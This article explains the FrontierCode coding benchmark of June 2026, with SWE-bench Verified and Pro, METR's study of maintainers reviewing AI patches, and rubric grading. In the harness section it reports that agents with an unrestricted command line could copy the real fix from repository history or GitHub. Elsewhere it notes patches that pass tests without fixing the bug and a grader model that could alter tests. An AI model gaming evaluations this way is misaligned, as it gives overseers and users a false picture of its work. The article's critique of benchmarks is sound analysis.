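# The first FrontierCode results of June 2026, led by Claude Opus 4.8

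## Coding benchmarks and the models of spring 2026

FrontierCode is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and marking rules, for AI systems that write software. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published it on 8 June 2026 to measure whether the people who run an open-source project would accept a change written by an AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first. It scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, about twice the 6.3% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came second (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

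Those scores are low for models that did well on older coding benchmarks, mostly because the benchmarks differ in what they count as a good answer. The older ones check that the code works, but open-source projects require more than working code.

### How a project takes in a change

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, a collection of files with a record of every earlier version. Each recorded version is called a commit. Anyone can read and copy the code, but only a few people, called maintainers, can accept changes to the official copy.

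A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a public note describing the problem. Someone then writes a fix on a private copy of the code and submits it as a pull request, which shows the lines the fix would add and remove. Many projects immediately run their automated tests on it. A maintainer reads the code, comments, often asks for changes, and then either closes the pull request or merges its edits into the official code.

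Contributors can make many decisions between the opening of an issue and the merging of a fix. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, a user reported that a function accepted a `copy` option but ignored it. The user wasn't sure that this was a bug. The pull request that closed the issue retired the option instead of making it work, and added a warning for anyone still using it. The contributors worked out the wording of the warning in discussion.

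Maintainers have to look after the code they merge, so they may ask for more work on a patch (a set of code changes) even if it fixes the bug. The patch might rewrite files that didn't need to change. Its new tests might also pass while the bug is still present, so they wouldn't catch the bug if it returned.

### Grading by hidden tests

SWE-bench, the benchmark that made real repositories the standard material for testing coding models, was built from past pull requests. A merged pull request that closed an issue supplies a problem and, if its author also wrote tests, a way to check other solutions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after each fix. They dropped tasks in which no test went from failing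 to passing, which left 2,294.

An agent, meaning a model that can act on files and run commands, attempts each task as follows.

1. The evaluator sets the repository back to the commit just before the human fix.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase. It does not see the tests that will judge it.
3. The agent edits the files, and those edits form its patch.
4. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests worked all along, and they catch a patch that breaks something else.
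5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

Finding where to edit is a large part of the work. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the average human fix changes about 33 lines.

Nobody reads the patch in this procedure, so grading takes little effort and is repeatable, but the result is only as reliable as the tests. Tests that cover too little let a wrong solution pass (a false positive), and tests that require a detail missing from the issue reject a correct one (a false negative). The scikit-learn task had the second problem because its hidden test required the exact text of the warning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the task as nearly impossible for an agent that had seen only the issue.

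Even perfect tests would not answer the maintainer's other questions. The research group METR had maintainers review AI-written patches directly for its 2026 study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which was separate from FrontierCode.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

By spring 2026 two descendants of SWE-bench mattered for comparing models. OpenAI made one of them, SWE-bench Verified, with the original team in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious fault in the description or the tests. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones, as OpenAI acknowledged. The developers estimated that 196 of the final 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take over an hour.

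The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro a year later. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, wanted tasks that needed larger code changes and less risk that the answers had appeared in models' training data. They excluded fixes of ten lines or fewer, chose public code under licences that discourage its use in commercial training data, and bought private code from startups. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks, but most comparisons use the 731 public ones, which cover four languages according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

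| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865, of which 731 public |
| Repositories | 12 | 41, of which 11 in the public set |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript in the public set |
| Size of the human fix | One or two lines in 161 of the 500 tasks | 107 lines across 4 files on average |
| What the agent reads | The original issue | A rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect |
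| Who or what grades | Tests | Tests |

The extra text in Pro addresses a fault that remained in Verified after it was cleaned. In one Verified task, from the Python tool pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Pro gives such names in advance. This makes the tasks somewhat less realistic, because contributors to real projects rarely get such complete instructions. Deng and colleagues say that their set-up measures how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it handles a vague one.

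The pylint case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI had engineers audit 138 Verified tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Because the sample was chosen for those failures, the share is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks. The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite details of certain tasks or their fixes from memory, which means that some of the benchmark had leaked into their training data. OpenAI stopped publishing Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of the same problem.

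### Harness and reasoning effort

A language model only produces text. To repair a program, it needs a harness, sometimes called a scaffold, which is software that can open files, run commands and save edits. The harness sends the model the task, the model responds with an action such as a search for a function name, and the harness carries out the action and returns the output. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Anthropic makes a harness called Claude Code, and OpenAI makes one called Codex. Deng and colleagues ran every model in the same open harness, SWE-agent, and stopped each attempt after 50 turns.

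The harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4's results on a small version of SWE-bench differed about tenfold between the worst harness and the best. More recent differences are smaller but still large enough to change a ranking. CAIS ran OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Pro in both Codex and Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. The models scored higher in Codex, by margins ranging from about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5. GPT-5.4 mini beat GPT-5.4 nano in Terminus-2 but lost to it in Codex, by less than two points each time, so the reversal may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in Terminus-2 than in the result Anthropic had published, so a company's own set-up doesn't always give its model the best score.

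A harness also limits what an agent can access. CAIS found that agents with an unrestricted command line could find the real fix in the repository's stored history or download it from GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub before running its comparison. In a harness without these restrictions, the same model could score higher by copying the fix.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and while it acts. Claude Opus 4.8 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, the level affects all of the model's output, including its actions, so a model on low effort also makes fewer and shorter tool calls. In a coding task, this could mean that it reads fewer files and runs fewer tests. The model still thinks about hard problems at low effort, but less than it would at higher levels, because the setting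 is not a strict budget.

Companies name the levels differently. GPT-5.5 also has five, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists them as none, low, medium, high and xhigh, with no max. The "xhigh" setting may not produce the same amount of thinking in OpenAI's models as in Anthropic's, and Anthropic warns that levels can shift even between its own models.

Changing the harness can unintentionally change the effort level. Claude Opus 4.7 defaults to high effort when a developer calls the model directly. In Claude Code, the default is xhigh, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Two people could each report a result for "Opus 4.7 on default settings" but have tested it at different effort levels.

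A published score therefore describes a model run in a particular harness at a particular setting, and careful publishers give all three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers the benchmark's summer revision in *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page with a data file that records the harness and effort level for each result. OpenAI cautioned in *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) that it had run the model at xhigh in a research environment, where output can differ slightly from the public product's. For the June results, Lu and colleagues tried each model at every effort level and published its best score. This keeps a poor default from lowering a model's rank, but people who use the default may get weaker work than the score suggests.

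### Cognition and the models it compared

Cognition sells Devin, an agent that does programming jobs with little supervision, and trains its own software engineering models. Cognition's *Research* dates SWE-1.6, the last of these models before the benchmark, to 7 April 2026. Cognition also resells other companies' models as part of its product. On Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 4.8*, a customer praises the model for unattended engineering work and expects "faster capability gains for engineers building on Devin".

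Cognition buys from at least one company that it ranked. It also competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, since Claude Code and Codex do much the same job as Devin. The tie to Anthropic is relevant because an Anthropic model came first, but on its own it is weak evidence of bias. A company that builds on other companies' models also has a practical reason to find out which of them writes the best code.

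Five models matter most for the June comparison.

| Model | Maker | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May 2026 | Closed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | Open |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April 2026 | Closed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February 2026 | Closed |

Kimi K2.6 is the only model in the table whose weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are free to download. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on suitable hardware, while companies that keep them closed offer the model only as a service. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) reported the model's release by Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup. The licence allows commercial use but asks for attribution from products with more than 100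 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, gives the model's size as a trillion parameters (another word for weights), of which 32 billion are active at a time, so running it takes serious computing equipment.

Opus 4.8 had been out for eleven days when Cognition published its results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for more than three months. Google still offered Gemini as a preview (*Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*). Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.7 after six weeks, so three months is a real handicap, and the June ranking compares companies at different points in their release cycles.

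Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the model "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor". Anthropic already had a more capable class of models, which it was holding back from general release until it had stronger safeguards. A small number of organisations were already using one model from that class, Claude Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity work. On the overall capability index in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 ranked fourth of 189 models at its release and has since fallen to 21st of 240.

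## The March 2026 study of whether maintainers would merge SWE-bench patches

Three months before Cognition published FrontierCode, researchers at METR asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush published the results on 10 March 2026. They concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of those patches.

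The researchers were partly trying to explain why AI tools had slowed experienced open-source developers in an earlier METR trial, when models could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in that trial to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. The staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. They estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes, on average, to finish a patch that passed.

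The staff were not maintainers of those projects, though, and one model's work on 18 tasks is a small sample. The 2026 study used real maintainers, five models and 95 tasks. Its tasks were also much smaller, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier work.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

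The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers then reviewed each patch on GitHub and accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason.

The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a fix that the project had merged. Each maintainer also saw several solutions to the same issue. METR checked whether this made later reviews harsher or more lenient and found no sign of either.

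The reviews differed from normal work in two ways. The old copies of the projects couldn't run their usual automated checks, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. The second change favoured the models. In the 2025 study, all four patches that passed the human tests had inadequate tests of their own.

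The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check its main analysis's assumption that maintainers would refuse any patch that fails the tests. This assumption would be unfair to the models if the tests often rejected good work. The 31 patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Adjusting for that error rate barely changed the results, though the check is weak because METR hadn't picked these patches at random.

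### The correction for strict reviewers

Maintainers disagree with one another, so a refusal doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore treated 68% as full marks. It took each model's raw merge rate, meaning the share of all its attempts that maintainers would accept, and divided it by that baseline:

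corrected merge rate = raw merge rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its corrected rate is 50%, because 34 is half of 68. The test scores need no such correction, since every human patch passes the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI patches about as often as acceptable human ones. If they recognised some of the human fixes and approved them without careful review, the 68% is too high and the corrected scores for the models are too low.

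### The gap between tests and maintainers

Before the correction, merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.2). After it, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of AI patches.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after correcting for their strictness. They therefore refused about 60% of the patches that passed, or about 42% after the correction. Either figure could loosely be called "roughly half", but only the uncorrected average is "more than half". LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reported the uncorrected range as half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

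METR's error margins don't account for uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would still leave a corrected gap of roughly 16 to 29 points.

Even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores fell by about half. The gap varied by project, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn and 23.3 in Sphinx to 43.1 in pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, those differences could reflect the reviewer as much as the project.

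METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they would take a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests and went to a maintainer | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
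| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate. METR also describes no baseline correction for this analysis, so some of the sevenfold difference for Sonnet 4.5 may come from reviewers who were strict with everyone. METR is confident only that the tests overstate the horizon by a large amount.

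### Why maintainers refused patches

The maintainers could give one of three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or it worked but was poorly written, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. Those patches had passed the tests without solving the problem.

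Better tests could catch some of these errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project in which researchers wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184, or about a fifth. The researchers first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because those tests required details of the human fix. The patches were a different set from METR's, but a fifth is well below the share that the maintainers refused. This is consistent with quality, which tests don't measure, accounting for much of the remaining difference.

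Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. Maintainers rejected a third of the human patches, which gives his point some support. But the study's correction already accounts for maintainers being picky in general, and the models still did much worse than the human contributors.

The reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests but didn't work. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4. It improved mostly in that patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

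METR described GPT-5 as "substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic models". This hardly showed in the test results, where GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, between Opus 4's 60 and Sonnet 4.5's 63. But its time horizon based on maintainers' decisions was no longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. Models with similar SWE-bench scores can therefore differ a good deal in how much of their work a project would accept. The Anthropic models did better here, as Opus 4.8 did in June. However, the comparison involves only one OpenAI model in one harness, and GPT-5.5 may not share GPT-5's weakness.

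### The limits of the finding

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it warns against treating the 68% and the models' scores as a fair comparison between people and AI. Each model had a single attempt at a task, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. Many of the quality problems were departures from a project's standards, and METR thinks better prompting could probably fix a lot of them.

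Merge rates in everyday use are much higher. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 59% from Claude Code, 54% from Cognition's Devin and 43% from Copilot. These figures are compatible with METR's because the work is different. The pull requests include documentation changes, which projects merged 84% of the time, compared with 64% for bug fixes. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent, and some owners of small projects accept nearly anything. One commenter on the forum LessWrong described merging every AI pull request on a personal project and dealing with any problems later.

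The study also provides little evidence about the models of 2026. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the study included none of the five main models in the June comparison. The Decoder pointed out that much of the recent excitement about AI coding concerned GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the study also left out.

It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Corrected merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, and METR calls this only suggestive. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed.

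The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that models had not improved at programming for more than a year. Its author repeatedly left out one model, fitted a line to the others and measured how well that line predicted the missing one. A flat line had the smallest squared error, 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a steady rise. Five data points are too few to support the conclusion, because leaving one out can tilt a sloping line a long way, which gives the flat line an advantage even if merge rates are rising. Commenters added that the sample mixed larger and smaller models and stopped before a jump in quality that many users had noticed with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

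Becker, one of the study's four researchers, also expected the gap to be temporary. According to The Decoder, he argued that capabilities were doubling every three to six months, fast enough to close even a tenfold gap quickly.

### How the claim became attached to FrontierCode

When FrontierCode came out in June, some launch-day posts and an aggregator's headline presented "more than half unmergeable" as its finding. Cognition's announcement doesn't make that claim. Lu and colleagues cite METR's work to explain why they built a new benchmark, but they give no percentage from it. They stretch it slightly by applying it to both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, since METR's maintainers reviewed only patches from Verified.

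METR's study and FrontierCode are easy to confuse because both concern mergeable code and both criticise SWE-bench. Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter whose writer had contributed to FrontierCode, distinguished them on launch day by introducing METR's finding with the word "Separately". But it added in the same sentence that the FrontierCode report had measured and addressed the problem of false positives. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Cognition had confirmed METR's figure of one half.

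Lu and colleagues at Cognition examined agents' attempts to see how often each benchmark's grader made a mistake, and they report a false positive rate 81% lower for FrontierCode than for SWE-bench Pro. They count only wrong solutions that the grader accepts as false positives. In an appendix, METR uses the term for any patch that passes the tests but that a maintainer would still refuse, even if the code works and is just badly written. A grader could therefore have no false positives by Cognition's definition and still have many by METR's.

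The maintainers who worked with Cognition wrote new tasks from their own projects and set the grading criteria, and the June scores come from models' attempts at those tasks. Lu and colleagues report no maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches, so Opus 4.8's 13.4% is not an estimate of how many of its SWE-bench patches a project would merge. METR's "roughly half" isn't one either, because the maintainers in its study never saw a patch by Opus 4.8.

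## How FrontierCode graded a patch in June 2026

FrontierCode's maintainers wrote down in advance what they would check in a review, and software applied those criteria to each patch. The scores therefore depend on how well the criteria capture a maintainer's judgement and how reliably the software applies them.

### How maintainers made the tasks

Cognition worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who together maintain 36 repositories. These include Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs, and the chat platform Mattermost. The developers produced 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each, or at least 6,000 hours in total.

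The maintainers picked the tasks by hand. Lu and colleagues describe some as drawn from chains of several pull requests and others as freeform requests, whereas SWE-bench used only single pull requests. The tasks cover three times as many programming languages as those in SWE-bench Pro. The patches are smaller than in some rival benchmarks because Cognition wanted the difficulty to come from quality standards rather than the amount of code.

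Each task has a reference solution, the benchmark's example of a good answer. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in 60% of the June tasks, this solution differs from the pull request the project merged. Some difference is unavoidable when a task combines several pull requests. But Cognition also reports that its audits for the later version often found subtle edge cases in the projects' own solutions. If the same was true in June, models had to meet a stricter standard on some tasks than the project had applied to its human contributor.

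Lu and colleagues report no score for human patches, so it is unclear how close to 100% a competent contributor would get. One way to find out would be to grade the projects' merged code by the same criteria, much as METR did to get its 68% baseline.

### What the agent received

Lu and colleagues published one example task, from a C++ project they call jsonschema. This is probably Sourcemeta's command-line tool for JSON Schema, a format for describing what a data file may contain. The software directory Ecosyste.ms describes that tool as a C++ program that uses CMake, a build system also mentioned in the task's instructions.

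The program printed warnings from various places in its code. The agent had to write one function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in the codebase. The function had to add the prefix "warning:" and print to standard error, the channel that command-line programs use to report problems, whether or not the user had turned on the `--verbose` option.

The rest of the prompt gave the project's general guidelines, like those many projects keep in an AGENTS.md file for coding agents. They covered how to build and format the code and which testing tools to use. The agent also had to add or edit tests unless existing ones clearly covered the change.

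FrontierCode's task descriptions are on average a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, so the agent has to infer more from the codebase. Lu and colleagues say this gives the agent the same context as a human contributor, although a human could also ask the maintainer a question.

### Six things to grade

The list of criteria for a task is called a rubric. Its items cover six aspects of a patch.

| Aspect | What the grader checks | Method |
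|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Whether the patch solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model adapts for complex tasks |
| Regression safety | Whether the rest of the program still works | Shell commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Whether the code builds and follows the project's automatic style checks | Shell commands that must finish without an error |
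| Test correctness | Whether the agent's own tests detect the problem | Running those tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Whether the patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's check |
| Code quality | Whether the code is readable, well designed and in keeping with the project's conventions | A language model's review of the patch |

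The hidden tests work much like those in SWE-bench. The shell commands are also routine, since most projects run a build and a style checker on every pull request.

The grader also checks the agent's own tests, which is less common. A test for a bug should fail while the bug is present, so the grader runs the agent's tests on the original code and requires them to fail. This catches empty or irrelevant tests. The check is weaker for tasks that add a new function, such as `LOG_WARNING`, because any test that calls the function will fail on the original code, however little the test checks.

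To limit a patch's scope, the maintainer can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. The maintainer can also cap the number of changed lines, the growth of the code or the number of files in the patch. Where counting isn't enough, a language model checks that the edits stay within a certain part of a file, such as a single function. These limits penalise a patch that fixes a bug but also tidies unrelated code. They could also penalise a sound solution that needs more lines than the maintainer expected.

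Cognition built a tool called mutagent for tasks with many valid solutions, to avoid failing correct patches as SWE-bench Verified did. Mutagent uses a language model to read the agent's patch and edit the tests to match the patch's names and wording. The model may also edit the application code so that it works with the tests. The grader then runs the edited tests.

Lu and colleagues describe these tests as deterministic, meaning that they give the same result every time. That is true of running the tests, but a language model edits them first and could edit them differently another time. It could also change a test so that it passes despite a real bug, or fix the bug while adjusting the application code. Lu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

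To grade code quality, a language model scores the patch using a written instruction from the rubric. The patch meets the criterion if its score reaches a set threshold.

### Blockers, pass rate and score

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover problems that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover problems a maintainer might complain about but accept, such as those of style and readability.

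An attempt passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is then the share of the rubric's total weight that it earned:

score of an attempt = (weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all criteria) if it meets every blocker, and 0 otherwise

In this invented example, a task has five criteria. Three are blockers: the fix works (weight 4), existing features still work (2), and the patch stays within two files (1). The other two are non-blockers: the code follows the project's naming rules (2), and it is easy to read (1). The weights add up to 10.

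| Attempt | Criteria missed | Weight earned | Passes? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10 | Yes | 100% |
| B | Naming rules | 8 | Yes | 80% |
| C | Two-file limit (a blocker) | 9 | No | 0% |

The pass rate is two out of three, or 67%, and the average score is 60%. Attempt C earned more weight than attempt B but scores zero because it missed a blocker.

The average score can never be higher than the pass rate. A failed attempt adds nothing to either, while a passing attempt counts as a full 100% towards the pass rate and at most 100% towards the score. The two are related as follows:

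average score = pass rate × average score of the attempts that passed

Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. The share of its patches that met every blocker is a separate figure, which was at least 13.4% and probably a little higher.

Later in June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on all 150 tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, its passing attempts earned about 93% of the available weight on average. Missed blockers lowered its score by 42.4 percentage points, and missed non-blockers lowered it by only 3.8. This suggests that, at least for this model, the score depended mostly on which criteria the maintainers chose as blockers.

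Cognition ran each model five times on every task at each reasoning effort and averaged the results.

### Why Opus 4.8 failed the `LOG_WARNING` task

Some of the program's warnings run over several lines. One of the task's blockers required the agent to send the whole of such a message through `LOG_WARNING`. In simplified form, the code should look like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
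              << "Second line\n";
```

Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line only. It sent the others directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to standard error, so a test that checked only the program's output would give the same result for both. `LOG_WARNING` prints its prefix and then returns a stream, an object that the program can send more text to. In this task, that stream is standard error, which the other version writes to directly through `std::cerr`.

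The difference would appear if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING`, for example to write warnings to a file. The first version would write the whole message to the file, while Opus's version would write only the first line there and still print the rest on the screen. The developer would then have to find and fix every such message, and avoiding that work is a main reason for having a single function.

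There is a good argument for making this fault a blocker. The task was to bring all warnings under one function, and Opus left parts of some warnings outside it, so it arguably didn't finish the job, which is more than a style problem. A maintainer who merged the patch would also be accepting code that looked finished but could cause a bug later.

The case against the zero is that the program does everything the prompt specified. The instruction to use the function for every message of the form "warning: <message>" could be read as covering only the line with the prefix, and the guidelines don't cover multi-line messages. In an ordinary review, a maintainer could point out the problem in one comment and the contributor could fix it in minutes, but FrontierCode gives the patch the same score as code that doesn't compile.

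Lu and colleagues call the preferred version "idiomatic", meaning that it follows the usual style of the language. Elsewhere they give idiomatic code as an example of a soft quality, so this blocker looks closer to their description of a non-blocker. But the risk to later changes is real, and the request was specifically about putting warnings in one place. A maintainer could reasonably refuse to merge the patch for those reasons, though a zero is harder to defend as a measure of how much useful work the model did.

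Opus made the same choice consistently, so this blocker probably caused it to fail the task in most or all of its runs. In a set of 50 tasks, that one decision could lower its score by up to two percentage points.

### Quality control

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing a rubric is subjective. The maintainer chooses the blockers and the weights, and a gap in the rubric can let a model score well with poor work. Cognition therefore put each task through several checks before using it.

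The maintainer first wrote down the reason for each rubric item, then tried to cheat by acting as a lazy or hostile programmer and looking for a wrong or incomplete solution that would still pass. Cognition also had its own agent, Devin, look for ways to cheat. If a cheat worked, the rubric needed a stricter or an additional criterion.

Next, the maintainer wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference. If the grader rejected it, the rubric was too rigid. But a single alternative can't represent every good solution, and whoever wrote the rubric may struggle to think of an approach it doesn't anticipate.

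The maintainer also wrote four solutions of different quality, meant to get scores spread between 0 and 100%. If the grader gave them all similar scores, or put them in the wrong order, the weights or criteria needed work. Graded scoring needs this step, unlike pass/fail tests, because a graded score is useful only if better work gets more credit.

An experienced contributor then reviewed the task with its author over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher did a final review with both of them. Any reviewer could send the task back, and most tasks went through more than one revision. Researchers also solved a random sample of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair. Lu and colleagues don't give the size of that sample or how often the researchers' solutions passed. A low pass rate among people who understood the task would suggest that the blockers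 were too strict.

These checks are much more thorough than SWE-bench's original filtering, in which no one reviewed each task individually. They are better at catching mistakes than at settling differences of opinion. The `LOG_WARNING` blocker seems deliberate, since Andrew He, a Cognition engineer and competitive programmer, reviewed the models' behaviour on that task and the company chose the task as its public example. Another maintainer might still have made `LOG_WARNING` a non-blocker.

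### Language models as graders

Cognition prefers to use ordinary tests for anything a program can check reliably, and language models for softer qualities. A contributor to the benchmark estimated that language models grade about 60% of its roughly 3,000 criteria.

A language model can judge things that no test can, such as whether a new function duplicates one the project already has. But it can misread a patch, or give the same patch different marks on different runs. When the score is close to the threshold, a small change in marks can turn a pass into a fail.

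Random mistakes of this kind mostly add noise. Bias is more serious, because it can favour one company's models over another's. A grading model might give higher scores to code that resembles its own. Lu and colleagues don't name the model that did the grading in June, but this bias could have helped Opus 4.8 if it was a Claude model, or GPT-5.5 if it was a GPT model. There is no evidence that either happened. Cognition could have tested for the bias by grading the same patches with models from two or three companies, but Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

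The effect of any bias in the grading model depends on which checks Cognition used it for. If it graded only non-blockers, the effect would be small, since non-blockers lowered Sonnet 5's score by less than four points in total. If it also graded blockers, one wrong verdict could take an attempt from nearly full marks to zero. Scope checks can be blockers and can involve a language model, so at least some of the risk comes from blockers.

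Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams' work, has described one way to check a grader like this. Its own system also has a language model score patches against a weighted rubric, without telling the model who wrote them. Faros ran the system on several hundred patches for about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and compared the verdicts with the test results. It treated high scores for patches that had failed the tests as the most suspicious, because they suggest a lenient grader. This method can find the model's errors about whether code works, but not its errors about readability or design, which the tests don't measure. To find those, Cognition would need to compare the model's verdicts with maintainers' on the same patches, and Lu and colleagues give no figures for how often the two agreed.

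### The 81% claim

Cognition's main evidence that its grader is accurate is one figure, which Lu and colleagues describe in two ways. They start their post by saying that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Later, they say that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", which also covers false negatives. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, made the narrower claim on X, citing about 80% fewer false positives.

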